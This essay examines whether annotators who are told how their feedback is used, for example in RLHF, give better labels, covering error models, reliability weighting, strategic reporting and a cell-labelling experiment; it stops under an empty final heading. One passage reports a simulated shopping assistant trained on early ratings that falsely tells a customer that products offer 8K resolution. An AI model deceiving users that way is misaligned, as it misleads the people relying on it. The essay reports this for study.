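# Does Knowing How Their Feedback Will Be Used Make Annotators' Feedback Better?

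## What annotators are told and what good feedback means

Data annotators add human judgements to the material that developers use to train and test AI systems. An annotator might outline an object in a photograph, mark a post as hateful, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. Much of this work is divided into small tasks on online platforms, and the people who do it often know little about the system their answers will shape. Whether they would do it better if they knew more depends on what "more" and "better" mean, and each can mean several unrelated things.

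### From a judgement to a trained model

The central case for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) divides RLHF into four steps.

Annotators start by ranking two or more responses that a model wrote to the same prompt. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed crowdworkers two responses at each turn of a chat and asked which was better. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI collected rankings of four to nine responses per prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 comparisons, one for each pair.

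If several annotators judged the same item, the developer next combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. The developer then uses these records, known as preference data, to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. The gap between two responses' scores predicts how often people will prefer one to the other. Under the conversion that Bai and colleagues used, a response that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce responses with high scores. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons directly.

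A recorded preference carries little of the annotator's reasoning. Someone who checked the facts leaves the same record as someone who chose the same response because they liked its tone. Bai and colleagues let workers mark how strongly they preferred a response, then dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred response only has to beat the alternatives on the screen, so it can win even when every option is wrong.

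AI models now supply much of this feedback, far more cheaply than humans do. According to Lambert, nobody outside the leading laboratories knows the exact mix of human and AI feedback. Those laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage and need people to establish ground truth.

### One task, four kinds of knowledge

Requesters have good reasons to split annotation into small pieces. *CrowdMOT* (2020), a study of crowdsourced video labelling, gives the usual ones. Each piece takes a worker little time or thought, many people can work at once, and earlier research had found that the results were better and came faster. The drawback is that a worker may see only one piece.

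In the format that Bai and colleagues used, an annotator might see a user's question, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?", and two responses. Response A says this is fine for a few days at the normal dose. Response B is three times as long, says it depends on the tablets, and suggests asking a pharmacist. The annotator is told to choose the more helpful and honest response, then moves on to the next item in the queue, a birthday poem.

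The table adds one kind of knowledge at a time to that bare screen.

| Kind of knowledge | What the annotator gains | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: why the developer wants the labels | A note that the choices will train an assistant for a pharmacy chain's website | The annotator may take more care, or lean towards caution |
| Context: the situation of the item | The user's earlier messages, which mention being 74 and taking lisinopril and a water tablet | The question now concerns one person and particular drugs |
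| Standard: the rule to apply | An instruction to prefer the response that raises a serious risk, even at the cost of length | B's length stops counting against it |
| Expertise: knowledge from before the task | Nothing new on the screen, but the annotator is a pharmacist | The annotator knows that ibuprofen with those two drugs can injure the kidneys |

These don't substitute for one another. An annotator who reads about the lisinopril but has never heard of the interaction gains nothing from the context. A pharmacist without the context can only answer that it depends, which is response B. An annotator following the rule would choose B without any medical knowledge, but would also choose a response that made up a serious risk. Annotators can't learn from the purpose which response is right, so if knowing it helps, it does so by changing how hard they try or what they think matters.

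Real tasks mix the four unevenly. *Early Experiences with Crowdsourcing Airway Annotations in Chest CT* (2017) describes a job posted on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform where such jobs paid around five cents. The job's title, "Save lives by annotating airways!", emphasized its purpose. The instructions gave workers, who had no medical training, a standard to follow: draw two ellipses, one around the inside of the airway and one around its wall, or a small circle in the corner if no airway is visible.

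*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) took nearly the opposite approach. Its participants evaluated five language models' responses to workplace tasks, after confirming that they understood each task and found it realistic. The researchers did not reveal that AI had written the responses, but afterwards they asked nearly all participants whether they had had enough information and context to judge. A study can therefore withhold part of its purpose while taking care to provide context, so we can infer little about the value of one from a finding about the other.

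### Good for whom?

Suppose ten annotators judge the ibuprofen item and split six to four. Whether that is a bad result depends on what the developer wanted from them. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, and the same knowledge can improve their work in one role and ruin it in another.

In the first role, which Coyne calls extension, annotators stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case themselves. An annotator who departs from what the designers would have said has made a mistake, and the designers may freely overrule it. Annotators benefit most from knowing the standard, along with worked examples and enough context to apply it. Knowing the purpose also helps to the extent that it lets them guess what the designers would want in a case the rule overlooks. Expertise can help, but a pharmacist who thinks the company's rule is too cautious, and marks accordingly,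 spoils the data for this use. Coyne allows one exception, which is when the designers want whatever is medically true. Annotators should then track the truth, and expertise helps them do so.

The second role of feedback is as evidence, where annotators know something that the designers do not. On a factual matter such as a drug interaction, annotators need expertise and context. Telling them which answer the designers favour would do damage, because the designers would mistake their own opinion, repeated back to them, for confirmation. Telling annotators the purpose also seems risky. An annotator who pictures a pharmacy's website may favour a more cautious answer about ibuprofen, even though the drug is no more dangerous in that setting.

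Developers can also use annotators' judgments as evidence of what the public thinks, for instance about whether a joke is offensive. This requires annotators who are typical of the public or good at judging what it thinks. Giving them a company rule to follow makes their judgments worse evidence, and so does specialist training if it makes them less typical.

Coyne's third role is authority. A representative group of annotators acts as a kind of small legislature, and its verdict gives the developer a reason to act whether or not the developer agrees. Coyne doesn't claim that a lone crowdworker has this authority, which requires representative selection and the developer's consent. Knowing the purpose matters most in this role, since people can hardly exercise authority over a decision they don't know they are making. Coyne suggests asking annotators directly whether the system should be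 able to produce the output. Designers spoil the result if they impose their own standard or screen out people for disagreeing with it.

Developers have not always chosen a role for annotators on purpose. Coyne reads Ouyang and colleagues as a case of extension, since they wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and Bai and colleagues as a case of evidence, since they mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Coyne also warns of "fragmentation", in which vague instructions lead one annotator to guess at company policy, another to give a personal view and a third to imagine the community's, and the reward model is trained on the mixture. Coyne's example is Ouyang and colleagues' request for outputs that are helpful, truthful and harmless. That seems a little harsh, because the same instructions went on to define "helpful" at some length,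 with examples. The general worry stands, but it is only an argument so far, since Coyne tested no annotators and says the effect of instructions still needs experiments.

### Applying a rule or giving a view

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had earlier made a simpler distinction in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, with hate speech as their main example. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply one belief that the guidelines spell out, while in descriptive labelling they give their own view. A social media company that must enforce a content policy wants prescriptive labels, and a researcher who studies how people differ over hate speech wants descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets neither capture the range of opinion nor encode any one opinion consistently.

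Prescriptive labelling corresponds fairly well to Coyne's extension. Descriptive labelling covers both the survey of public views and the small legislature, and the annotator might not be able to tell those two apart. Factual questions don't fit neatly into either kind of labelling, because they have a right answer but the developer still wants the annotator's own judgement.

Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and received detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition. Average agreement between annotators was 73.9% in the first group, 93.7% in the second and 72.5% in the third.

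The raw percentages make agreement in the first and third groups look stronger than it was. Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement. It equals (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 for the three groups, respectively. The first group's kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, so its observed 73.9% was only slightly better than chance.

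Members of the third group were told about "criteria" and had a definition in front of them, but they still disagreed as much as people who were giving their personal feelings, and there was no systematic difference in which posts divided each group. Röttger and colleagues conclude that annotators with thin instructions fall back on their own views. A developer who collected labels that way would believe the labels followed rules when they actually recorded the annotators' opinions.

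The experiment measured only agreement, so it can show that members of the second group applied the guidelines alike, but not that they applied them correctly. Guidelines are also hard to write and never cover every case. When annotators disagree under a rule, either someone misapplied it or the rule was inadequate, and developers usually lack the records to determine which. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators seldom note which guideline they relied on for an item, and proposes storing that with the label.

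### What the usual measures miss

Agreement is the easiest measure of quality to obtain, since it requires only a second annotator. It makes sense when all annotators are trying to give the same answer, whether that is the designers' opinion or a fact. Coyne argues that it should not be used when annotators represent a divided public, because their disagreement is then the finding. Even when annotators are all trying to give the same answer, they can agree and be wrong. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Clicking a link would have exposed the fault, but the researchers had not expected much fact-checking, and the workers evidently did little. Adding more annotators of the same kind would not average out an error they share.

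Annotators can also agree because they fear penalties. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025, describes workers who keep unusual judgements to themselves because departing from the instructions can cost them their payment. The review is a thematic synthesis and does not estimate how much agreement arises this way, but high agreement on a platform with strict penalties deserves some suspicion.

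A second approach compares annotators' labels with reference labels, often written by the developer's own staff. Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Ouyang and colleagues used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement when they selected annotators. If the annotators' job is extension, 63% is poor. If their job is evidence, the figure is hard to interpret, because the workers may have been careless or may have seen something the researchers missed. Reference labels include their authors' errors, and a developer who hires only people who match those labels will never find the errors.

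The third measure, the performance of the trained model, comes closest to what developers care about, and it can show that labels were useful even if they look bad by the other two. Despite the 63% figure, the reward models that Bai and colleagues trained on their crowdworkers' choices did much better than plain language models on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so they had learned roughly what was intended from noisy labels. But somebody also has to judge the trained model's performance, and if the judges are the same pool of annotators, with the same blind spots, the test is circular. Crowdworkers preferred the responses of Anthropic's model to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, but Bai and colleagues told readers to treat this result with caution.

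Ratings can also mislead when they are given too early. *RLHS* (2025) describes a simulation in which a language model played the customers of a shopping assistant. One customer needed 8K resolution, which none of the products had. An assistant trained on ratings given before customers learned the outcome falsely claimed that two products offered it, while an assistant trained on ratings given with some hindsight said that none did. This is one example with no real people, but it shows that a satisfied rating given before the customer has used the product may not reflect whether it meets their needs.

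### Answers with no opinion behind them

All of these measures assume that the annotator had a judgement to report. Survey researchers learned long ago not to assume this. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *The Science of Data Collection*, argue that labelling resembles answering a questionnaire, which takes four mental steps: understanding the question, recalling relevant information, combining it into an answer, and fitting that answer to the options given. People take shortcuts at every step. They also often have no settled opinion until asked, and then form one from the cues available, including the question's wording and the previous item.

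Missing knowledge can harm this process at different steps. Without a standard, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, so they answer different questions. Without expertise, annotators find nothing relevant when they search their memory, and without context, they have too little information to combine. Knowing the purpose isn't tied to any one step, though it might affect whether annotators bother with all four.

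The survey comparison also gives reason to doubt that giving annotators more information will improve their feedback. Eckman and colleagues cite findings that survey respondents tend to skip instructions and don't open definitions, especially if they think they already know the concept. Annotators also don't readily admit to having no view. In one labelling experiment that offered half of the annotators a "don't know" option, fewer than 3% chose it.

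Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for ratings with no opinion behind them in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM they found 44 cases in which the same person had given an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated "Hello", followed by a chatbot's polite greeting, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Of these 44 inconsistent cases, they classed 25 as non-attitudes, the survey-research term for answers with no opinion behind them, and another 14 as preferences formed on the spot. In PluriHarms, one person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to much the same request worded differently.

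In their most striking result, removing the more inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The errors did not cancel out, because the more consistent half rated content about 13 points more harmful on average.

The 18.6% figure needs careful interpretation. "Inconsistent" here means something looser than giving "Hello" three different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues divided the spread of a person's scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the spread in random batches of that person's scores. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so an annotator who carefully separates the mild from the severe will look inconsistent too. In a simulation that drew five annotators at a time, drawing only from the consistent half changed the majority label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent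 half changed it on 11, so some of the label changes probably come from almost any change in who votes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtered labels would train a better model.

Missing information could explain at least some of this. One annotator scored the same neutral reply to "Do you think Kanye is a good role model?" at 87 and then at 54. A standard for such questions would have settled whether the reply was properly balanced or evasive. Someone who knew about reactors would have recognised that the two sabotage requests were the same. It is less clear what information would have helped the annotator who scored "Hello".

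Ghafouri and colleagues did not test this explanation. They worked mainly with ratings that other teams had collected, and they never varied what annotators knew. They do report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. This counts against plain carelessness, but the cause could still be fatigue, a slider that is hard to set precisely, or questions that nobody has a view on. A direct test would have the same people score the same items twice, some of them with the missing rule or background and some without. The hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues comes closest, but it measured whether people agreed with one another, not whether each of them would give the same answer a week later.

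## When a few informed annotators should beat many uninformed ones

A developer who doubts the quality of its labels can buy more of them or pay for better-informed annotators. More labels help when annotators make different errors, because one annotator's overly high score partly cancels another's overly low one. They don't remove errors that annotators share, such as the preference of Anthropic's crowdworkers for responses with dead links. A short formula from statistics separates these two kinds of error and shows when a small informed group is worth its price.

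### What more annotators can and can't fix

Suppose n annotators score the same response and the developer takes the average. Each score is the judgement that the developer wants, plus a bias b that every annotator shares, plus a personal error. The personal errors average zero over many items, and their variance, s², measures how widely they scatter. The correlation r measures how far two annotators' personal errors move together. At r = 0 one person's error gives no clue to another's, and at r = 1 everyone makes the same error. The expected squared error of the average is then

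b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Every score contains the same bias, so averaging doesn't reduce it, and it adds b² to the error however many annotators there are. The rest of the error is the variance of the averaged personal errors. The variance of the sum of n personal errors has n variance terms of s² each and n(n − 1) covariance terms of rs² each, one for each ordered pair of annotators. Dividing by n² and rearranging gives the second part of the formula. Only (1 − r)/n shrinks as n grows, so even an infinite crowd would have an error of b² + s²r.

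Both b and r describe mistakes that annotators share, but b covers mistakes that consistently go in one direction, such as giving an extra half point to any response with links, while r covers mistakes that change direction from item to item. For example, r rises if most annotators misread one ambiguous question in a response's favour and the next one to its disadvantage.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies the same formula to hiring panels, peer review and AI judges, and converts it into an effective number of independent judges, n/[1 + (n − 1)r]. This number cannot exceed 1/r. In Arbuzov's example, twelve evaluators trained so alike that their biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. The panel's moment-to-moment noise, which Arbuzov treats as independent between evaluators, still falls to 0.29 of one person's. The panel's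 verdicts therefore look much steadier than one person's but are almost as biased.

Some biases do no harm. Arbuzov points out that if the same judges score every model on a leaderboard, their general leniency can't change which model wins, but a preference for particular models can. Likewise, in preference data, the harmful biases are those that favour one kind of response over another.

Knowing the standard should reduce b if annotators had all been applying the same wrong rule, and s if each had been applying their own. Context and expertise should reduce both b and s if annotators had been guessing at facts. But people who study the same guidelines or trained in the same profession may make the same mistakes, which would raise r. The size of b also depends on what the developer wants, since a company rule can remove bias from policy labels but add it to a survey of public opinion.

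### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, crowdworkers share a large bias (b = 0.5) and scatter widely (s = 1), but their errors are otherwise only weakly correlated (r = 0.05). Informed annotators have less bias (b = 0.1) and scatter less (s = 0.8), but their shared training makes their other errors more correlated (r = 0.3). A crowdworker's label costs 1 and an informed annotator's costs 10, though real price gaps vary with the task.

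A budget of 20 buys twenty crowdworkers, with an error of 0.25 + [0.05 + 0.95/20], or 0.348. The same budget buys only two informed annotators, with a higher error of 0.01 + 0.64[0.3 + 0.7/2], or 0.426. With a budget of 50, the informed group has the lower error.

| Budget | Crowdworkers: number and error | Informed annotators: number and error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 people, 0.348 | 2 people, 0.426 |
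| 30 | 30 people, 0.332 | 3 people, 0.351 |
| 40 | 40 people, 0.324 | 4 people, 0.314 |
| 50 | 50 people, 0.319 | 5 people, 0.292 |
| Unlimited | 0.300 | 0.202 |

The crowd starts with the lower error because averaging over twenty people already removes most of the error that averaging can remove. Spending more on crowdworkers after that reduces the error very little. Five informed annotators do better than any number of crowdworkers could, since the crowd's error never falls below 0.30.

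Fairly small changes reverse these results. At a budget of 50, the crowd does better if the informed annotators' correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.4, which raises their error to 0.343. The crowd also does better if informed annotators cost 15 each, because the developer can then afford only three. At a budget of 20, the informed group does better if its price halves, or if the crowd's bias is 0.6 instead of 0.5.

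The result is most sensitive to the crowd's bias. If that bias falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the budget at which informed annotators overtake the crowd rises from about 36 to about 440. If the bias falls below 0.39, they never overtake the crowd. So before hiring specialists, a developer should ask whether one missing piece of information causes most of the crowd's bias. Telling crowdworkers to click the links might reduce the bias enough to make specialists unnecessary.

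Developers often collect only one label per item, so they can't average several annotators' labels for the same response. The reward model does something like averaging across items, because it fits one pattern to thousands of labels. As a result, it smooths over scattered errors but learns the errors that annotators share.

### How agreement can rise without accuracy

Suppose three annotators each get 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent. We should expect any two of them to both be right on 49 questions and both be wrong on 9, so they agree on 58. A majority vote of all three would be right on about 78.

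If all three trust the same misleading cue and get the same 30 questions wrong, they agree on all 100 questions, but each annotator and the majority vote are still right on 70. In general, two annotators with accuracy p agree on a share 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − r) of questions, where r is the correlation between their errors. Their agreement therefore rises with r even if p stays the same.

Screening annotators by agreement would make this worse. A fourth annotator who recognized that the cue was misleading and answered every question correctly would agree with the others on only 70 questions, so the screening would remove that annotator first.

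Two studies of AI judges show that even a modest correlation between errors can make a panel worth far fewer independent votes than it has members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong together on 51 items (5.1% of the total), when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes worth about 2.18 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder case, in which ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21. Even when they were unanimous, their verdict provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges would, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Human annotators may well be more varied than language models, so these figures are a poor guide to r for people.

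One response is to stop treating agreement as proof that a label is right. *JABER* (2026), a quality-control method for labels from humans and AI, allows for the possibility that judges agree because they share a bias.

### Estimating who is reliable

If annotators differ in quality, a developer can try to give the better ones more weight without knowing beforehand who they are. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) does this while training a language model to classify text. It assumes that an annotator's label follows the model's own prediction with probability β and is otherwise picked at random from the K options. Training adjusts the model and each annotator's β together. Annotators whose labels fit a pattern that the model can learn get a high β, and those whose labels look random lose influence.

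The method worked well on real crowd labels of uneven quality. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it on labels of whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, using the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, the method raised a mid-sized model's accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4%. Most developers would see less variation in quality than this pool had. On emotion labels from trained raters of similar quality, the method made almost no difference.

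This method has trouble when there are only two options, as in most preference data. On one two-option benchmark with simulated annotators, it gave an annotator who was right 90% of the time a β of only 0.28, though it still ranked the annotators correctly. An older method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each annotator's error rates by comparing their labels with other annotators' labels, and it can fail badly when most annotators are unreliable. In one simulation with a single reliable annotator and two who were usually wrong, a model trained on Dawid–Skene labels scored 19.4%, compared with 44.9% for training on the raw labels and 56.6% for the newer method.

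The simulations didn't include errors that every annotator, including the reliable ones, made on the same items. It's hard to see how the method could catch such an error. If everyone rewards dead links, the model learns to predict that reward, and the annotators who give it most consistently look the most reliable.

Related methods for preference data have a similar weakness. They can do a lot to reduce the effects of scattered error and of an unreliable minority, but they can't supply information that no annotator in the pool has. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates annotators' reliability together with the hidden true preference. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison its own weight and depends on most comparisons being reliable.

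### Careful or guessing

So far s has been fixed, but annotators partly choose it when they decide how hard to try. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model that choice. For each comparison, the annotator judges carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. A careful annotator prefers response A with probability p, the share of the population that would prefer it. The label therefore favours A with probability 1/2 + η(p − 1/2).

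The annotator sets η by weighing the value of the pay against the burden of effort. Each further step towards perfect care adds at least as much burden as the last. Pay can depend on spot checks of the work. If it doesn't, the annotator gains nothing from effort and guesses every time.

This model doesn't depend on what the labels are for. Purpose would matter only if it added a reward of its own, because the annotator values doing an important job well, or made effort less of a burden, because a meaningful task is less tedious. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the burden of effort is 2η², so a little more care adds to it at a rate of 4η per unit. If the hope of a bonus makes care worth 2 per unit, the annotator stops at η = 0.5. If knowing the purpose makes it worth 3, η rises to 0.75. When 80% of people would prefer A, the chance that the label favours A then rises from 65% to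 72.5%.

That is a real improvement, but the developer could have been just as confident that A is ahead by collecting about two and a half times as many labels at the old level of care. More labels would work because those chosen at random dilute the majority's preference but don't reverse it.

Careless annotators may share a bias rather than choose at random. Suppose they pick the longer response whenever they aren't paying attention, while 80% of careful judges prefer the shorter one. At η = 0.5, only 40% of labels favour the shorter response, so the majority is wrong, and collecting more labels only makes the wrong answer look more certain. At η = 0.75, 60% of labels favour it and the majority is right, because the extra effort has reduced the shared bias. The dead links suggest that inattention does sometimes push labels in one direction, so I would put more weight on this model than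 on the coin-flip one.

 

Liu and colleagues also compare two ways of checking annotators' effort. An expert can relabel a sample of the annotator's work, but many comparisons are close calls on which careful people differ. On three of four preference datasets, even an ideal check of this kind would need roughly 100 to 500 items per annotator. The developer can instead include some items twice and see whether the annotator repeats the answer, which often takes fewer items and needs no expert. This catches annotators who answer at random, but it would miss someone who always picks the longer response.

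### Annotators who want a particular result

The annotator in that model doesn't care how the trained system behaves, but someone who knows what the labels are for might care a good deal. Suppose four annotators give a response 4 out of 10, and a fifth wants the average to be 6. An honest 6 would produce an average of 4.4, but reporting 10 would raise it to 5.2, closer to what the fifth annotator wants.

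The median, or middle score, is 4 in both cases, so exaggerating gains nothing. More generally, annotators who want the result as close as possible to their own ideal score can't move the median closer to it by misreporting. But the median also discounts honest outliers. If the fifth annotator is a pharmacist who gives 10 because nobody else recognised a correct warning, the median doesn't reflect that knowledge.

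To gain from exaggerating their scores, annotators need to know how the developer combines the scores and have some idea of what others will say. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. This is a problem for anyone who wants annotators to act as a small legislature, because people who understand their power over a system can more easily abuse it.

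*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that annotators can also manipulate a system trained on comparisons. In one of its examples, put here in everyday terms, one annotator cares only about friendliness and another only about accuracy. Response A scores 1/2 on both qualities, while response B scores 3/4 on friendliness and 0 on accuracy. If both annotators answer honestly, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 3/4. If the first annotator answers as though they also disliked accuracy, A's total drops to 1/2 and B wins, which leaves the first annotator 1/4 better off and the second 1/2 worse off.

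A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting like this. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic annotator can make some existing methods almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. They also prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. That voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and both options may be useless.

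They settle for a method in which the possible gain from lying shrinks as each annotator labels more comparisons. The method estimates each annotator's preferences separately, takes the median on every feature of the responses, and chooses the system that does best under cautious assumptions about the estimates. The result requires that a system can vary each feature independently, which seems doubtful for qualities such as length and detail.

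The loss looks much smaller on real preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a lottery that picks an annotator at random for each question and answers as that person would. Nobody gains by lying, because an annotator's report only counts when the lottery picks them. The paper measures welfare by how well a system satisfies people's estimated preferences, so its figures don't measure factual accuracy. Compared with the system with the highest total welfare, the lottery lost 15.7% of welfare on choices about kidney allocation, 26.0% on chatbot responses, 31.0% on food donations and 41.8% on trolley problems. The loss was smaller where majorities were larger.

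Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons, behaves much like this lottery. It becomes strategyproof in the limit where each annotator always gives the same answer to the same question, provided the training questions resemble those the system will face. Ordinary RLHF may therefore be harder to manipulate than the worst cases suggest, although the person who gave "Hello" three different scores was far from that consistent. Neither paper tested whether real annotators misreport.

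### Annotators who know they are teaching

Annotators who want the system to do well may also change their answers, and people do sometimes alter their choices to teach an AI. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies what happens when the learner is wrong about whether it is being taught. In its example, walking on the pavement is always allowed, and a robot has to infer from watching a person walk whether the grass is allowed too. When it is, a "literal" person, who is just going somewhere, uses grass and pavement equally often, while a "pedagogic" person, who is teaching the robot, always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

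Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden, and the person takes the pavement. A literal person would do this every time if the grass were forbidden and half the time if it were allowed, so a robot built to expect a literal person puts the chance that it is forbidden at two-thirds. If the person was in fact teaching, the robot should be certain that the grass is forbidden, so it has learned too little. A robot built to expect a teacher becomes certain on weak evidence if the person is literal.

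Milli and Dragan prove that a teacher with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal person with a robot that expects a teacher, in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. A teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does, because Milli and Dragan define teaching as improving on literal behaviour given how the robot learns. A literal robot does at least as well with a literal person as any other robot could, including one that expects a teacher.

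This is reassuring for developers who tell annotators about the purpose and leave the training method alone, but only if annotators know how the system learns. Teaching can mislead a learner that considers more possibilities. Suppose the robot also considers that a person might prefer grass. A teacher might take the grass five times in a row just to show that it is allowed. A literal person with no preference would do that only one time in 32, so the robot will probably conclude that the teacher prefers grass. Similarly, an annotator who wants an assistant to mention drug interactions might pick every response with a warning, even a needless one. A reward model that treats those choices as literal preferences would learn to favour warnings everywhere.

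Milli and Dragan tested their theory on data from an earlier experiment in which 60 Mechanical Turk workers moved through a grid where each tile colour was either safe or lost them points. In the teaching half of the experiment, workers knew that another person would learn from their route and that the learner's points would add to their bonus. These workers tended to visit several safe colours and loop over them. As the theory predicted, the robot designed for teachers did worst with people who weren't teaching. Surprisingly, it did no better than the literal robot even with those who were.

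Part of the explanation is that people vary. The literal model better described 89.7% of workers in the ordinary condition, but the teaching model better described only 70.0% of those asked to teach. In simulations, that mixture lowered the accuracy of the robot that used the teaching model to 90% and barely affected the one that used the literal model. Estimating how much each person was teaching didn't solve the problem, because a model that predicts people's behaviour better can still be worse at inferring what they want. A developer who tells annotators that they are teaching should therefore expect only some of them to teach, and would be unwise to train a system that depends on knowing which ones do.

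## Experiments that tell workers what their work is for

People who learn the purpose of a labelling job might work harder at it, and they might also change their answers to shape the system that will learn from them. The models of effort and teaching allow for both responses but don't predict the size of either. To measure them, researchers have run randomised experiments in which everyone does the same task but only some people are told what it is for. In some of these experiments, researchers study purpose as a source of motivation. In a newer series, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis study it as a reason to teach the system.

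### Marking cells for cancer researchers

The largest test of motivation is Chandler and Kapelner's *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012). They hired 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers, 1,318 in the United States and 1,153 in India, who thought they had taken an ordinary image-labelling job. Each image contained 90 cells, and workers had to click as close as possible to the centre of each one, which took about five minutes per image. They earned ten cents for the first image, nine for the second, and so on down to two cents, and could then continue at that rate for as long as they liked.

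Everyone first watched a training video they couldn't skip. One group heard that researchers had more medical images than they could label and needed ordinary people to help identify tumour cells. The researchers also thanked this group, and used words such as "tumor" and "cells" 16 times before the first image. A second group heard only how to do the task, with the cells described as "objects of interest". The third group received the same instructions as the second, plus a warning that nobody would record their labels. They could leave at that point, and those who stayed had to acknowledge the warning again in a quiz.

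| | Helping cancer researchers | No purpose given | Labels to be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers assigned | 845 | 798 | 828 |
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Average images, among those who labelled any | 7.12 | 6.11 | 5.94 |
| Cells marked within five pixels of the centre | 93.0% | 90.4% | 88.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
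| Average hourly earnings | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

Giving the work a purpose clearly increased how much of it people did. After adjusting for country, participation was 4.6 percentage points higher in the cancer group than in the no-purpose group. The share of workers who labelled at least five images was 8.5 points higher, a relative increase of nearly 23%. Multiplying participation by average output gives about 5.7 images per recruited worker in the cancer group, 4.7 in the no-purpose group and 4.3 in the group whose labels were worthless. In that last group, the drop in participation narrowly missed statistical significance, and the drop in output was far from significant.

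The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. At the two-pixel tolerance, the cancer group scored 2.5 points higher than the group given no purpose, but that comparison gives every worker equal weight, however many images they labelled. When Chandler and Kapelner gave every image equal weight instead, the gain shrank to 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. The smaller figure is more relevant to a developer, who is paying for labelled images.

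Part of the gap between the two figures may come from the people who kept going longest. Work by people past their tenth image was about 14 points less accurate, probably because the most prolific workers were rushing. Telling workers the purpose kept more of them at the task for longer, so it may have added more hurried labels. This can't explain the whole gap, though, because adjusting for the number of images, the particular image, and the worker's age and sex raised the estimated gain only to 1.4 points.

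The standard error on the 0.7-point estimate implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 2.6 points to a gain of about 4.0, which rules out a large improvement in accuracy but not a modest one. Accuracy rose by 3.9 points among American workers, though the gain was significant only after adjustment for other factors. It fell by 3.1 points among Indian workers, which could be chance. Chandler and Kapelner had expected Indian workers to care less about meaning, since more of them relied on the platform as their main income. They found no such difference in participation or output, which is a reason to be cautious about the difference in accuracy.

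Differences in who stayed could also hide a small improvement. If learning the purpose persuaded some half-hearted people to stay, their poor work would lower the cancer group's average. But the extra participants made up only about 5% of those who labelled anything in that group, so even if they had been 20 points less accurate than everyone else, they would have lowered the average by only about one point.

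### What happens when the work is pointless

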